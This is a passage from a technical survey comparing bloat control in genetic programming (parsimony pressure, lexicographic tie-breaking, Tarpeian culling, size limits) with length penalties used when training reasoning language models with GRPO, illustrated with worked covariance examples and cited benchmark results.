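The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Aggarwal and Welleck used GRPO to train DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, an open reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They drew budgets at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens and set $\alpha$ to 0.0003 per token. At that weight, a wrong answer that exactly matches the budget scores higher than a correct answer that misses it by more than 3,333 tokens.

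On mathematics benchmarks, L1's average response length came within about 3 percent of the requested length. At short budgets, L1 was about 20 percentage points more accurate than S1, an earlier method that inserts text to end the reasoning when a response gets too long. A second version, L1-Max, treats the budget as an upper bound.

In the group of four responses, the budget changes the pressure on length. The table gives the covariance between reward and length for two weights on the length term. Length is in hundreds of tokens, and the weights are per hundred tokens. Without a length term, the covariance is 0.5.

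| Budget in tokens | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25 | −1.0 |
| 400 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 600 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 800 | 0.75 | 2.0 |

With a budget of 200 tokens, every response is at or above the budget, so the reward is a constant minus a fixed penalty for each token. With a budget of 800, every response is at or below it, so the same formula rewards each extra token. A budget of 500 has no effect on the covariance because the short responses miss it by as much as the long ones.

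At a weight of 0.05, average length initially grows whatever the budget, because the correct answers are longer on average and the budget term is too weak to outweigh that. Even a 400-token budget, which is below the average response length of 500 tokens, leaves a covariance of 0.4.

The result depends on the scale of the lengths, however, because the covariance of correctness and length grows in proportion to length, while the effect of the budget term grows with the square of length. If every response and the budget were five times as long, the 0.05 weight would exactly cancel the growth in response length for the budget that is now 2,000 tokens. At ten times the length, the same weight would shorten responses.

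Tied groups also train the model to follow the budget. If all four responses are correct, $\alpha$ cancels under GRPO just as a fixed coefficient does, but the reward now pushes responses toward the requested length instead of making them shorter. Average length initially grows by 141 tokens per unit of $\eta$ with a budget of 600 tokens and falls at the same rate with a budget of 400.

### Where the pairing fails

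Zhang and Mühlenbein's method adapts the penalty per node, which is the same for every program in a generation. L1 keeps the penalty per token fixed and applies it to the difference between the output's length and a budget that can vary by prompt. A single update can therefore reward extra tokens on a prompt where the output is under budget and penalize them on one where it is over.

The finished model also takes the budget as an input, so it can produce a 500-token or 3,000-token response on request. Genetic programming has no equivalent, because the program a run produces has a fixed size.

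The size schedules in the previous section are closer to a budget, since they can also push size up or down toward a target. But they control only the average, so two programs of 200 nodes and two of 800 meet a 500-node target exactly, whereas L1 would penalize four responses with those lengths. Dynamic limits apply to individual programs, but only as an upper bound, so L1-Max resembles them more than the exact version does.

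### Penalties that depend on the solve rate

*Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang et al., 2025) provides a closer counterpart to the adaptive coefficient. Its length penalty for a prompt grows with the prompt's solve rate, the share of sampled responses that are correct, so it penalizes extra tokens more on problems the model usually solves than on those it usually fails. Training DeepScaleR-1.5B this way cut its average token use by about half without a significant loss of performance.

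The simplest such penalty is $\beta q\,\ell$, where $q$ is the solve rate. With $\beta = 0.1$ per hundred tokens, the original group of four, in which half the answers are correct, has a coefficient $\beta q$ of 0.05, and the covariance falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If all four are correct, the coefficient doubles and the covariance is −0.5. If all four are wrong, the coefficient is zero, which removes the pressure toward short wrong answers that a fixed penalty creates.

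GRPO's normalization partly undoes this design, because the length-penalty coefficient cancels when every answer is correct. A rule that keeps the coefficient slightly above zero on unsolved problems would be worse, since it would restore the full pressure toward short wrong answers.

The solve-rate penalty and Zhang and Mühlenbein's coefficient both penalize size heavily once performance is good. Before that point, the older coefficient falls as the best program improves, while the solve-rate penalty rises with every gain. Language-model training can also penalize length differently for easy and hard problems in the same update, whereas a genetic programming run usually has one problem and one coefficient.

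Li and colleagues get a similar effect by multiplying the task reward by a length factor:

$$\hat R_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group. A response with a reward of zero loses nothing for being long, so the average cost of length in a group rises with its solve rate.

After 800 training steps, the model used 58 percent fewer tokens on MATH500 than one trained with standard GRPO and scored 88.7 instead of 87.2. On the harder AIME 2024, it used 32 percent fewer and scored 44.0 instead of 41.0. The larger saving on easier problems is consistent with length pressure that grows with success, although answers to easy problems may also contain more filler to remove.

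### Learned multipliers

Constrained training adjusts the price automatically to meet a goal. Suppose the trainer wants the highest reward with an average length of at most $B$. The standard method subtracts $\lambda(\ell - B)$ from each reward and, after each update, changes the multiplier by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \kappa(\bar\ell - B)\big)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how fast it reacts. The price rises while responses are too long and falls while they are too short. Within one update it is an ordinary fixed penalty.

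Over a run, the multiplier works like covariant pressure with a target size, but it reacts more slowly because it approaches the required coefficient through repeated updates, while the covariant formula calculates it at once. In the group of four, the coefficient that stops growth is 0.1 per hundred tokens. If the budget is 450 tokens and $\lambda$ starts at zero and gains 0.01 per update for every 50 tokens of excess, it needs up to ten updates to reach 0.1, and responses keep growing in the meantime. $\lambda$ then keeps rising until the average length is back at 450, by which time it may be too high.

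The trainer can instead minimize length subject to a minimum accuracy. The relative weight on length then falls when accuracy is below the minimum and rises when it is above. This version is more like Zhang and Mühlenbein's threshold, because performance determines the weight on length.

Under GRPO's usual normalization, $\lambda$ cancels in tied groups, so neither version can fully control the pressure there. The controller can remove it by setting $\lambda$ to zero, but it can't reduce it gradually.

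### A budget for each problem

A single budget is too large for some problems and too small for others. Li and colleagues found that a 4,000-token threshold left MATH500 scores almost unchanged but lowered AIME 2024 scores by 8.5 points.

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026), in *HAPO*, set a separate reference length for each problem, equal to the shortest correct response that the model has produced for it so far. If $h$ is this reference, the length score is based on

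$$f(\ell,h) = \cos\!\left(\min\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\ell}{h},\ \pi\right)\right)$$

which falls from 1 for a very short response to 0 at $\ell = h$ and −1 at twice the reference. A correct response receives 1 plus $f$, but never less than 0.3. A wrong response receives $f$ if it is longer than the reference and 0 if it is shorter. Until the model first solves a problem, length doesn't count.

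The reference $h$ can reverse the pressure on length from one attempt at a problem to the next. When the model first attempts the problem and produces the four example responses, there is no reference and the covariance is 0.5. The shortest correct response has 400 tokens, so $h$ becomes 400. If the model produced the same four lengths and results on its next attempt, the covariance would be about −0.2 and average length would start to fall.

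Both this method and dynamic limits set a length from the best result so far, but they define "best" differently. Silva's limit rises when a larger program achieves a new best fitness. Huang and colleagues' reference length falls when a shorter response is also correct. With right-or-wrong rewards, a correct response can be improved only in length, so the reference length can only fall.

Huang and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 mathematics problems and used each one five times. The table gives averages over GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024.

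| Starting model | Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 49% | 2% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 33% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 59% | 2% |

Huang and colleagues also retrained both L1 versions on the same problems and tested Arora and Zanette's method. Starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, HAPO used 19 percent fewer tokens than the strongest competitor at similar accuracy. The comparison may understate L1's performance, since L1 was originally trained on much more data. They also tested each L1 version with only one budget per benchmark, taken from HAPO's average length.

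Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes Toggle, a method that applies per-problem budgets to a much larger model. Toggle sets each budget from the lengths of correct responses at the start of training and then keeps it fixed. Training alternates between phases with and without budgets. In a budget phase, if the model's average accuracy on a problem is above a threshold, a correct response must also fit the budget to earn its reward. Moonshot reports 25 to 30 percent fewer output tokens with a negligible effect on performance.

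Toggle combines several ideas from genetic programming. Its accuracy threshold works like a staged penalty, except that it depends on the group's success rather than each candidate's. The alternation resembles Poli and McPhee's suggestion of switching parsimony pressure on and off. Moonshot introduced Toggle because models trained under rigid budgets had trouble using extra tokens when later allowed them.

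### When success raises the price too early

A penalty that grows with success can punish the behaviour that produced the success, and in Zhang and Mühlenbein's method a single good program can trigger this. Suppose the best program in the earlier table has 50 nodes and an error of 0.01. At a penalty of 0.02 per node, its adjusted error is 0.01 + 0.02 × 50 = 1.01. A program with 25 nodes and an error of 0.5 has an adjusted error of 1.00, so it ranks higher. With 100 training examples instead of ten, this wouldn't happen until the best error reached about 0.0001.

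This kind of mistake can correct itself. If the population loses its best program, $E_{\text{best}}$ rises, the coefficient drops and accuracy counts for more. A solve-rate penalty also eases when accuracy falls. Both methods can still make a run swing between learning a skill and losing it, especially if the measure of success is noisy. For example, a model that solves a problem 80 percent of the time will get all eight responses right in about 17 percent of groups, and in those groups the problem looks fully mastered.

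HAPO's reference can't be corrected in this way because it never rises. Suppose the model guesses the answer to a problem in 50 tokens and is right by luck, so $h$ becomes 50. Careful reasoning takes 500 tokens and is right 80 percent of the time. Each correct response of that length now earns 0.3 and each wrong one −1, for an average of 0.04. A 50-token guess earns 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, so it averages 0.10 if it is right 10 percent of the time. Training therefore favours guessing, even though careful reasoning is right eight times as often.

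The reward still ranks every correct response above every wrong one, as Huang and colleagues intended, but a problem arises when it is averaged over many attempts. Their accuracy losses of 2 to 5 percent suggest that such cases did not dominate training, and the model saw each problem only five times, which left little time for the reference length to shrink. They mention using the mean or median length of correct responses instead of the minimum, and either would reduce the effect of one lucky guess.

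## Lexicographic preference and correctness-gated length rewards

Huang and colleagues required HAPO's reward to be higher for any correct response than for any wrong one, whatever their lengths. Genetic programming has a selection rule that similarly puts fitness before size. The rule is attractive because nobody has to decide how much fitness a node is worth.

### Size as a tie-breaker

*Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure* (Luke and Panait, 2002) modifies tournament selection so that the fitter program wins and, if fitness is equal, the smaller one wins. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match. The rule uses only the ranking of fitness values, so it has no coefficient for weighing size against fitness. In two experiments it reduced tree size while maintaining good fitness, particularly when combined with a limit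 on tree depth.

A trainer can get the same order from a sum, $R + \lambda S$, if the length term is small enough. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference between two unequal rewards. The sum keeps the strict order if

$$\lambda\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min}) < \Delta$$

so that the whole range of the length term is smaller than the smallest gap in reward. Lucas arranged a fitness function this way in 1994. For right-or-wrong rewards the gap is 1, so with a maximum of 8,192 tokens, a linear penalty must stay below about 0.00012 per token. If the reward is the share of 100 tests that a program passes, the limit is a hundred times lower. If the reward can be any real number, no positive weight guarantees the order.

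*Think When You Need* (2025) derives a bound of this kind for rewards based on pairwise comparisons. In a group of $N$ responses, a correct response gains $\alpha$ for each wrong one and loses 1 for each shorter correct one. A wrong response loses $\alpha$ for each correct one. The lowest possible reward for a correct response is $\alpha-(N-2)$ and the highest for a wrong one is $-\alpha$, so correct responses always score higher than wrong ones if $\alpha$ is above $(N-2)/2$. For 16 responses, $\alpha$ must be above 7.

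The bound is stricter than a group-relative method needs, because the two extremes come from different groups. A correct response's reward is lowest when 15 responses are correct, and the one wrong response in that group loses $15\alpha$. If the method compares responses only within their group, any weight above $(N-2)/N$, which is less than 1, is enough.

### How a correctness gate differs

A correctness gate applies the length term only to correct answers:

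$$r = R + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,S$$

Arora and Zanette's reward is gated on correctness. Nohara and colleagues tried length-penalty weights of up to 1.0 in it, and at 1.0 a very long correct answer may score only slightly above zero.

Both methods rank the 400-token right answer first in the group of four and the 800-token right answer second. Lexicographic preference ranks the 200-token wrong answer above the 600-token one, while a gate leaves them tied. The table gives the change in average length, in tokens, for three versions of the group. The GRPO rows show the initial change per unit of $\eta$ when the length term has a very small weight.

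| Selection and length rule | Two right, two wrong | All right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament of two, no length rule | +50 | 0 | 0 |
| Tournament of two, lexicographic | 0 | −125 | −125 |
| Tournament of two, gated | +25 | −125 | 0 |
| GRPO, no length term | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, lexicographic sum | +100 | −224 | −224 |
| GRPO, gated | +100 | −224 | 0 |

In a tournament, the length tie-break acts even when a group mixes right and wrong answers, because some pairs contain two right or two wrong answers. GRPO instead compares each response with the group mean. With a lexicographic sum, the tiny length term has almost no effect in a mixed group because the gap of 1 between right and wrong answers is much larger. In a tied group, such as one where every answer is correct, only length varies, so dividing by the standard deviation makes the tie-break the whole training signal.

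Using ranks would bring GRPO closer to a tournament. *GOPO* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO for tasks without a checker. The variant gives the best response in a group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between. With the lexicographic order, the four responses would get 2, 2/3, −2/3 and −2. These advantages have zero covariance with length, so average length would initially stay at 500 tokens, as it does in the tournament. But GOPO ranks responses by reward alone, so combining it with the lexicographic order is only a suggestion.

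The treatment of wrong answers matters a great deal in training. Lee and colleagues' uniform length penalty ranked every right answer above every wrong one, yet accuracy collapsed. One of their two correctness-gated runs lost much less accuracy. Ranking right answers above wrong ones is evidently not enough to protect accuracy if the reward also favours short wrong answers over long ones.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports a more direct test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two training runs differed only in whether the length reward went to all answers or only to correct ones. The gated run had higher average accuracy and noticeably shorter responses. According to the paper, without a gate, a short wrong answer and a long right one can receive similar rewards, which weakens the pressure to shorten right answers.

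The shorter responses are surprising because a gate should restrain length less at first. With a linear penalty of 0.05 per hundred tokens, average length in the group of four initially grows by 54 tokens per unit of $\eta$ without a gate and by 70 with one. The gate's advantage in the experiment must therefore have come from the particular length reward or from later in training.

Some rewards apply a different rule to wrong answers. *ERR+* (2026) adds a bounded length term to the reward for correct answers and penalizes wrong answers only if they are longer than average. With a small enough weight, this gives the full lexicographic order on the group of four. However, when every answer in a group is wrong, length alone still determines the advantages.

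*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) includes a reward, LASER-DE, that does the opposite. It gives a bonus to correct answers within a target length and to wrong answers beyond it, presumably to encourage longer attempts at unsolved problems. If all four answers are wrong and the target is 500 tokens, GRPO initially lengthens responses by 200 tokens per unit of $\eta$ with LASER-DE and shortens them by 224 with the lexicographic sum.

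### Correct answers with negative advantages

A gate protects wrong answers from length pressure, but training can still discourage long correct ones. In the earlier example from *DRPO*, a correct response with a reward of 0.2 fell below its group's mean. The problem becomes more common as a model improves. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026), a report on two small language models built by a single researcher, found that a length reward penalized correct solutions for being long once more than two thirds of a group was correct.

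To see where such a threshold comes from, suppose that one long correct answer gets a reward of $w$, the other correct answers get 1 and wrong answers get 0. In a large group the mean reward is close to the share of correct answers, so the long answer's advantage turns negative when that share exceeds $w$. If $w$ is 2/3, this happens when more than two thirds of the answers are correct. Vollmer fixed the negative advantage with a one-line clamp. Such a clamp can raise any negative advantage of a correct answer to zero, although the group's advantages then no longer sum to zero.

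Li and colleagues argue that when most of a group is correct, such as 15 answers out of 16, no length penalty can avoid the problem, however small its weight. This is strictly true only when all 16 are correct. With even one wrong answer, the mean reward is below the typical correct reward, and a small enough penalty keeps every correct answer above the mean.

With the weight they used for mathematics, a correct answer can get a negative advantage. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, this happens when a correct answer is about 27 percent longer than average and the others are all the same length. If eight are correct, it would have to be about five times the average length.

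Groups in which every answer is correct are the hardest to handle, and researchers disagree about how to treat them. Li and colleagues leave them out. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) includes them. It applies a length reward only to correct answers on problems whose group accuracy reaches a threshold, which groups with no wrong answers always do. Responses became significantly shorter, and performance stayed close to its original level. Performance held up partly because the results come from the checkpoints with the shortest responses among those that lost no more than one point on a validation set.

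*Think When You Need* instead adds artificial correct or wrong samples to groups that would otherwise be tied. Under GRPO, this would also make the coefficient matter again. If all four answers are correct and the penalty is 0.01 per hundred tokens, the advantages of the 200-token and 800-token answers differ by 2.7 without an artificial sample. Adding a wrong answer raises the standard deviation to about 0.4 and shrinks the difference to about 0.15.

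### Why programs have to tie

Lexicographic parsimony pressure affects selection only when programs tie on fitness. In 5-bit parity, a program can get between 0 and 32 inputs right, so a population of 1,000 programs has at most 33 distinct fitness values and ties are unavoidable. In symbolic regression, error is a real number and ties are rare. A program can nearly always gain a little fitness by adding nodes that adjust its output slightly. If 180 extra nodes reduce the error from 0.5031 to 0.5030, the larger program wins despite its size. The plain rule failed on symbolic regression for this reason.

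Luke and Panait created ties by sorting programs into buckets by fitness and treating all programs in a bucket as equally fit. A program in a better bucket beat one in a worse bucket, and within a bucket the smaller program won. They used two methods to fill the buckets.

Direct bucketing divides programs into a fixed number of buckets of roughly equal size. With 1,000 programs and 100 buckets, the ten worst programs go into the first bucket, the next ten into the second, and so on. Any remaining program with the same fitness as the best one in a bucket also joins that bucket, so equally fit programs stay together.

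Ratio bucketing instead puts a fixed fraction of the remaining programs into each bucket. With 1,000 programs and a fraction of one half, the worst 500 share a bucket, the next 250 share another, then the next 125, until the best programs share buckets with few or no others. Size therefore decides most comparisons among poor programs, while fitness decides most among good ones. A correctness gate does the reverse, since length matters only among the successful responses.

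Bucketing makes the method usable when fitness is continuous, but the user again has to choose a setting. Large buckets can also hide real differences in fitness, because the method fills them by number of programs and ignores how far apart the fitness values are. In Luke and Panait's 2006 comparison, neither the plain rule nor its bucketed versions dominated a moderate linear penalty.

The tie-break works well when ties are plentiful. *Lexi2* (de Lima, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) adds it to lexicase selection, which goes through the training cases in random order and keeps only the programs that do best on each one. If several programs still remain, the standard method picks one at random, while Lexi2 picks the smallest. In the paper's four problems, a program could only get each case right or wrong.

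Lexi2, which adds a tie-break on size to lexicase selection, made programs smaller on all four problems. It significantly improved fitness on two and never significantly reduced it. On the 11-bit multiplexer, ordinary lexicase selection found a perfect program in 24 of 30 runs, and the Lexi2 versions did so in 29 or 30. The advantage was less clear on 5-bit parity, where ordinary lexicase selection succeeded 8 times and the Lexi2 versions between 7 and 12 times. The two best versions on parity measured size by the number of codons, the units of the encoded program, so the choice of measure may matter too.

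### What the tie-break guarantees on simple problems

Theorists have analysed the tie-break on problems much simpler than evolving a useful program. Most of them use a search called the (1+1) GP, which keeps a single tree and changes it at random by inserting, deleting or replacing leaves. The search accepts the new tree if it is at least as fit as the old one. With the tie-break, an equally fit tree must also be no larger.

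In the test problem MAJORITY, the leaves are $n$ variables and their negations. A variable earns a point if it appears at least once and at least as often as its negation. In ORDER, it earns a point if it appears before its negation. In both problems, a tree can have many extra leaves that don't change the score.

Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018), in *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming*, proved that with the tie-break the expected number of steps on either problem is proportional to

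$$T_{\text{init}} + n\log n$$

where $T_{\text{init}}$ is the number of leaves in the starting tree. The first term covers the removal of surplus leaves. The second is the time that random insertions need to supply every missing variable, like the time needed to collect a full set of cards from random packets. Surplus leaves can return only when the fitness rises, which limits how much the tree grows.

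Without the tie-break, the upper bound for MAJORITY is $T_{\text{init}}\log T_{\text{init}} + n(\log n)^3$, up to a constant factor. For ORDER, the bound depends on the largest size the tree reaches, which nobody had bounded. With the tie-break, the guarantee doesn't depend on how much the tree bloats.

It is less clear that the tie-break saves much time. Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019), in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, list this as an open question for MAJORITY. The bounds of Doerr and colleagues show a logarithmic saving with one variable, but the upper and lower bounds don't settle the question for more variables.

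*Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (Kötzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem on which the tie-break prevents success. In +c-MAJORITY, a variable earns a point only if it appears at least $c$ more times than its negation. When $c$ is 3 and the variable is absent, the first two copies add size without adding fitness. The tie-break rejects them, so a search that changes one leaf at a time never reaches the third. In experiments without the tie-break, the copies accumulated by chance and the search solved the problem efficiently.

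They also found a problem where the tie-break is necessary. In 2/3-SUPERMAJORITY, a variable counts if at least two thirds of its appearances are positive, and larger majorities earn slightly more. Each extra copy of a variable that already counts therefore brings a small gain, much like extra nodes in symbolic regression. Without the tie-break, the tree keeps growing and a fixed share of the variables will almost certainly never count.

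The tie-break can't stop growth that improves fitness, but it removes surplus leaves belonging to variables that don't yet count. A single insertion is then enough to make such a variable count. So the tie-break can help even where growth keeps improving fitness, provided that the harmful part of the growth doesn't improve it. Kötzing and colleagues also showed that a search with the tie-break can solve both problems by repeatedly joining pairs of trees and then removing the surplus leaves.

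These proofs don't apply to language models, but a failure like the one on +c-MAJORITY could plausibly occur in their training. Checking an answer might improve accuracy only after a model has learned several steps of the check. A response with only the first step would then be longer and no more accurate, so a length term would discourage it whenever the group's answers are all correct.

### Scores from reward models

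A tie-break on length needs tied scores, and how often these occur in language-model training depends on the grader. A checker that returns 0 or 1 produces at least one tie in every group of three or more responses. A reward model returns a real number, so exact ties are rare, as in symbolic regression. If longer responses nearly always score slightly higher, a strict tie-break on length will almost never take effect.

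In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example of responses that should tie. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", one reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not win a title there that year, scored −18.8, higher than Farah. They call such score differences between equally good responses oversensitivity and measure it through specificity, the chance that two equally good responses get the same score within some tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 points, the model's specificity on this prompt was 25 percent.

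A wider tolerance produces more ties but also hides real differences in quality. Viswanathan and colleagues analyse a case with two quality levels, in which noise can move a score by up to half the distance between them. They average the chance that two equally good responses tie (specificity) with the chance that a better response outscores a worse one by more than the tolerance. With raw scores, this average can't exceed 5/6 at any tolerance, but it reaches 1 if a cut-off halfway between the levels sorts the scores into two groups.

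In practice the levels aren't known, so the method estimates the uncertainty of each score by running the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off. It uses that uncertainty to group responses into discrete levels. In training on instruction following and mathematics, discrete scores were never significantly worse than the raw scores and often much better. They also made the model less likely to exploit a reward for style in ways that hurt the main task.

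This clustering is the closest language-model counterpart to bucketing. It improves on direct bucketing in one respect, because the clusters depend on which differences the reward model can reliably detect, whereas direct bucketing groups a set number of programs however much they differ. But the discrete scores are meant to reduce noise, and no length rule breaks ties within a cluster. Adding one would make the method fully parallel to Luke and Panait's, but a trainer would then have to handle groups whose responses all fall into one cluster, where GRPO would again make length the only signal.

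*PRISM* (2026), on improving prompts for image generators, divides scores for aesthetic quality and preference into ten levels with roughly equal numbers of training examples. This resembles direct bucketing, except that the boundaries come from a fixed training set rather than from the current candidates.

*Call Neighbours Yourself* (2026), on training models to search graphs, describes its reward as a lexicographic preference. A correct, well-formatted answer earns 1.0, and a correct but badly formatted one earns 0.6. Wrong answers earn 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 or 0, depending on how much of the procedure they followed. According to the paper, the values were chosen only for their order. But under GRPO, the values themselves also matter. In a group with rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the response that earns 0.6 is above the mean. Lowering its reward to 0.4 keeps the order but puts it below the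 mean, so training would discourage it.

*GOPO*'s rank-based advantages avoid this dependence on values, but they make near-ties more important. Two responses whose scores differ by 0.001 receive advantages a full step apart, as do two that differ by 10. Bucketing scores before ranking them would treat the first pair as tied.

### Multiplicative rescaling as a continuous gate

Li and colleagues extend the gate to continuous rewards by multiplying the task reward by the length factor given earlier, $S_i = 1/(1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell)$, so length reduces the reward by more when the task reward is higher.

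With right-or-wrong rewards, this is exactly a correctness gate. A wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, and a correct one earns $1 + (S_i - 1)$, where $S_i - 1$ is the length penalty. For $\alpha = 0.33$, the value used for mathematics, the correct answers in the group of four earn 0.79 and 0.65. Average length initially grows by 80 tokens per unit of $\eta$, compared with 100 without the factor.

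Their Proposition 3.2 separates the effects of length and quality. Using $\mu$ for a group average, the amount by which a response's rescaled reward exceeds the group mean is

$$RS - E[RS] = R\,(S-\mu_S) + \mu_S\,(R-\mu_R) - \operatorname{Cov}(R,S)$$

and GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of $RS$. The first term contains the length signal, weighted by the response's own reward. Under additive shaping the weight is a fixed $\lambda$. They conclude that multiplicative rescaling puts little pressure on length when rewards are low and more as they rise.

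Dividing by the standard deviation weakens this conclusion. If every response in a group has the same positive reward $r$, the length term is $r(S-\mu_S)$ and the standard deviation is $r\sigma_S$, so $r$ cancels. Four poor responses with rewards of 0.05 get the same advantages as four excellent ones with rewards of 0.95. The length pressure disappears only when the rewards are exactly zero.

The method nevertheless did well in experiments. The table lists scores followed by mean token counts. The first two rows are from step 800 of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

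| Model and benchmark | Standard GRPO | Multiplicative rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 41.0 / 12,885 | 44.0 / 8,760 |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 87.2 / 5,788 | 88.7 / 2,405 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 44.7 / 12,540 | 46.9 / 8,582 |
| 7B, LiveCodeBench | 42.4 / 10,956 | 41.6 / 7,504 |
| 7B, MultiPL-E (programming) | 71.1 / 4,794 | 70.9 / 2,127 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 33.9 / 1,993 | 44.1 / 859 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 85.8 / 2,374 | 85.9 / 1,377 |

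Responses were roughly 30 to 60 percent shorter. Scores rose in mathematics and fell slightly in the two programming rows. Li and colleagues argue that long responses spread the reward over many tokens that contribute little, so the higher scores may come from a clearer training signal.

The mathematics results can't show that multiplication is better than gating, since the two are equivalent there. Arora and Zanette's gate did much worse on MATH500 in the same comparison. Li and colleagues attribute this to the gate's division by the standard deviation of length. Their own factor divides by the average length, which doesn't approach zero when responses become similar in length. But in a group of correct answers, GRPO's normalization magnifies a one-token difference under either formula. Leaving out groups in which every response earns the maximum reward removes that effect, and may explain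 as much of the improvement as the new length factor does.

For conversation, they compared multiplication with a gate that penalized length only when the reward exceeded a threshold. At every threshold they tried, the gate produced lower task reward than standard GRPO and shorter responses than the original model. They blame the sudden change in reward at the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.2, improving a response from 0.69 to 0.71 lowers its final reward to 0.51. This is good evidence against penalties that start at a threshold. A gate that instead gave a bonus for brevity above the threshold would avoid the drop, but they didn't test one.

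A multiplicative length penalty still needs a suitable weight, $\alpha$. Li and colleagues chose the largest $\alpha$ for which, in a short trial, a top-scoring response of average length nearly always kept a non-negative advantage. In mathematics, a correct response of twice the average length loses about 20 percent of the reward it would earn at average length. In conversation, they used an $\alpha$ of 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than in mathematics, and doubling the length from the average reduces the reward by only 0.13 percent.

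Such a small weight can matter only when rewards are nearly equal. This is likely for good responses because the reward is a sigmoid of the reward model's score for the response minus its score for a reference response, and the sigmoid flattens out near 1. Two responses that beat the reference by 7 and 8 points get rewards of 0.9991 and 0.9997. If the better one is twice the average length and the other is average, the length factor reverses their order.

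Two responses that fall short of the reference by 7 and 8 points get rewards of about 0.0009 and 0.0003. The first reward is nearly three times the second, so a length factor of 0.13 percent cannot reverse their order. On conversational tasks, the method therefore behaves much like a tie-break among good responses. The sigmoid creates the near-ties that Luke and Panait had to create with buckets.

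## Tarpeian culling, hard limits and the treatment of overlong responses

The controls described so far change a candidate's score or rank according to its length. A blunter approach discards some long candidates. Genetic programmers give them the worst possible fitness or keep them out of the population. Language-model trainers stop every response at a maximum length, but they disagree about what reward to give responses that get cut off.

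### Culling a random share of large programs

The Tarpeian method takes its name from a cliff in Rome where executioners threw traitors to their deaths. Poli (2003), in *A Simple but Theoretically-Motivated Method to Control Bloat in Genetic Programming*, introduced it as a step that comes before fitness evaluation:

1. Compute the average program size.
2. Run and score every program of average size or less as usual.
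3. For each larger program, draw a random number. With probability $w$, give the program the worst fitness without running it. Otherwise, run and score it as usual.

The Tarpeian method penalizes only a random share of the programs that break a length constraint, whereas other methods penalized all of them. Poli says this creates "holes" in the fitness landscape that repel the population. He tested the method on two fairly hard problems and found it effective.

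A program of above-average size loses a fraction $w$ of its expected fitness. If the worst fitness is zero, the covariance of expected fitness and size becomes

$$\operatorname{Cov}(f,\ell) - w\operatorname{Cov}(f_+,\ell)$$

where $f_+$ equals $f$ for programs of above-average size and zero for the rest. In the group of four responses, only the 800-token response is both right and longer than average, so the second covariance is 0.75. A culling rate of 0.3 lowers the total from 0.5 to 0.275, and a rate of 2/3 brings it to zero.

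Luke and Panait found that a rate of 0.3 worked on all four of their problems, while high rates killed too many fit programs. If the best solution so far exists in five copies, all larger than average, the chance of losing all five in one generation is about 0.2 percent at a rate of 0.3 and 59 percent at 0.9.

Culled programs never run, so the method also saves computing time. If half the programs are larger than average, a rate of 0.3 skips 15 percent of the evaluations, and these would have been the slower ones. In Luke and Panait's tests, the method did well only when they used the saved evaluations for more search.

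Poli (2010), in *Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming*, removed the need to choose a rate by hand. The modified method sets the rate during the run so that average program size stays constant or follows a schedule. For a constant average under proportional selection, setting the expression above to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f,\ell)}{\operatorname{Cov}(f_+,\ell)}$$

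If fitness is never negative, programs below the average size can only lower the numerator, so $w$ is never more than 1. Culling is therefore always strong enough to stop expected growth. When smaller programs are fitter, the formula gives an impossible negative rate, so the rate has to be zero and the programs shrink, whereas covariant parsimony pressure would reward size.

### Limits on program size

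The more common control is an absolute limit on the size or depth of a tree, such as the depth limit of 17 in Luke and Panait's experiments. Replacing oversized children with copies of their parents fills the population with programs near the limit, because of the bias toward large parents that Silva described. Poli and colleagues note in the *Field Guide* that giving oversized children zero fitness avoids this.

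The treatment of oversized children determines whether being close to the size limit is an advantage or a handicap. Suppose that crossover damages half of the children it changes. A small parent never produces an oversized child, so half of its children are as fit as it is. A large parent exceeds the limit with 40 percent of its children. If copies of the parent replace those, the copies are all undamaged, as are half of the other 60 percent, so 70 percent of its children are as fit as it is. If the oversized children get zero fitness instead, the figure is only 30 percent.

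Luke and Panait found that a depth limit combined with another control nearly always beat either one alone, probably because the two act on different programs. A depth limit doesn't discourage growth in programs well below it, and a mild penalty or a tie-break can let a few trees become enormous.

### Three treatments of a truncated response

Language-model training also has an absolute limit on response length, because generation cannot continue indefinitely. A response cut off at the limit usually contains no final answer, so a checker marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound. The simplest treatment is to give it the same reward as any other wrong answer, such as zero.

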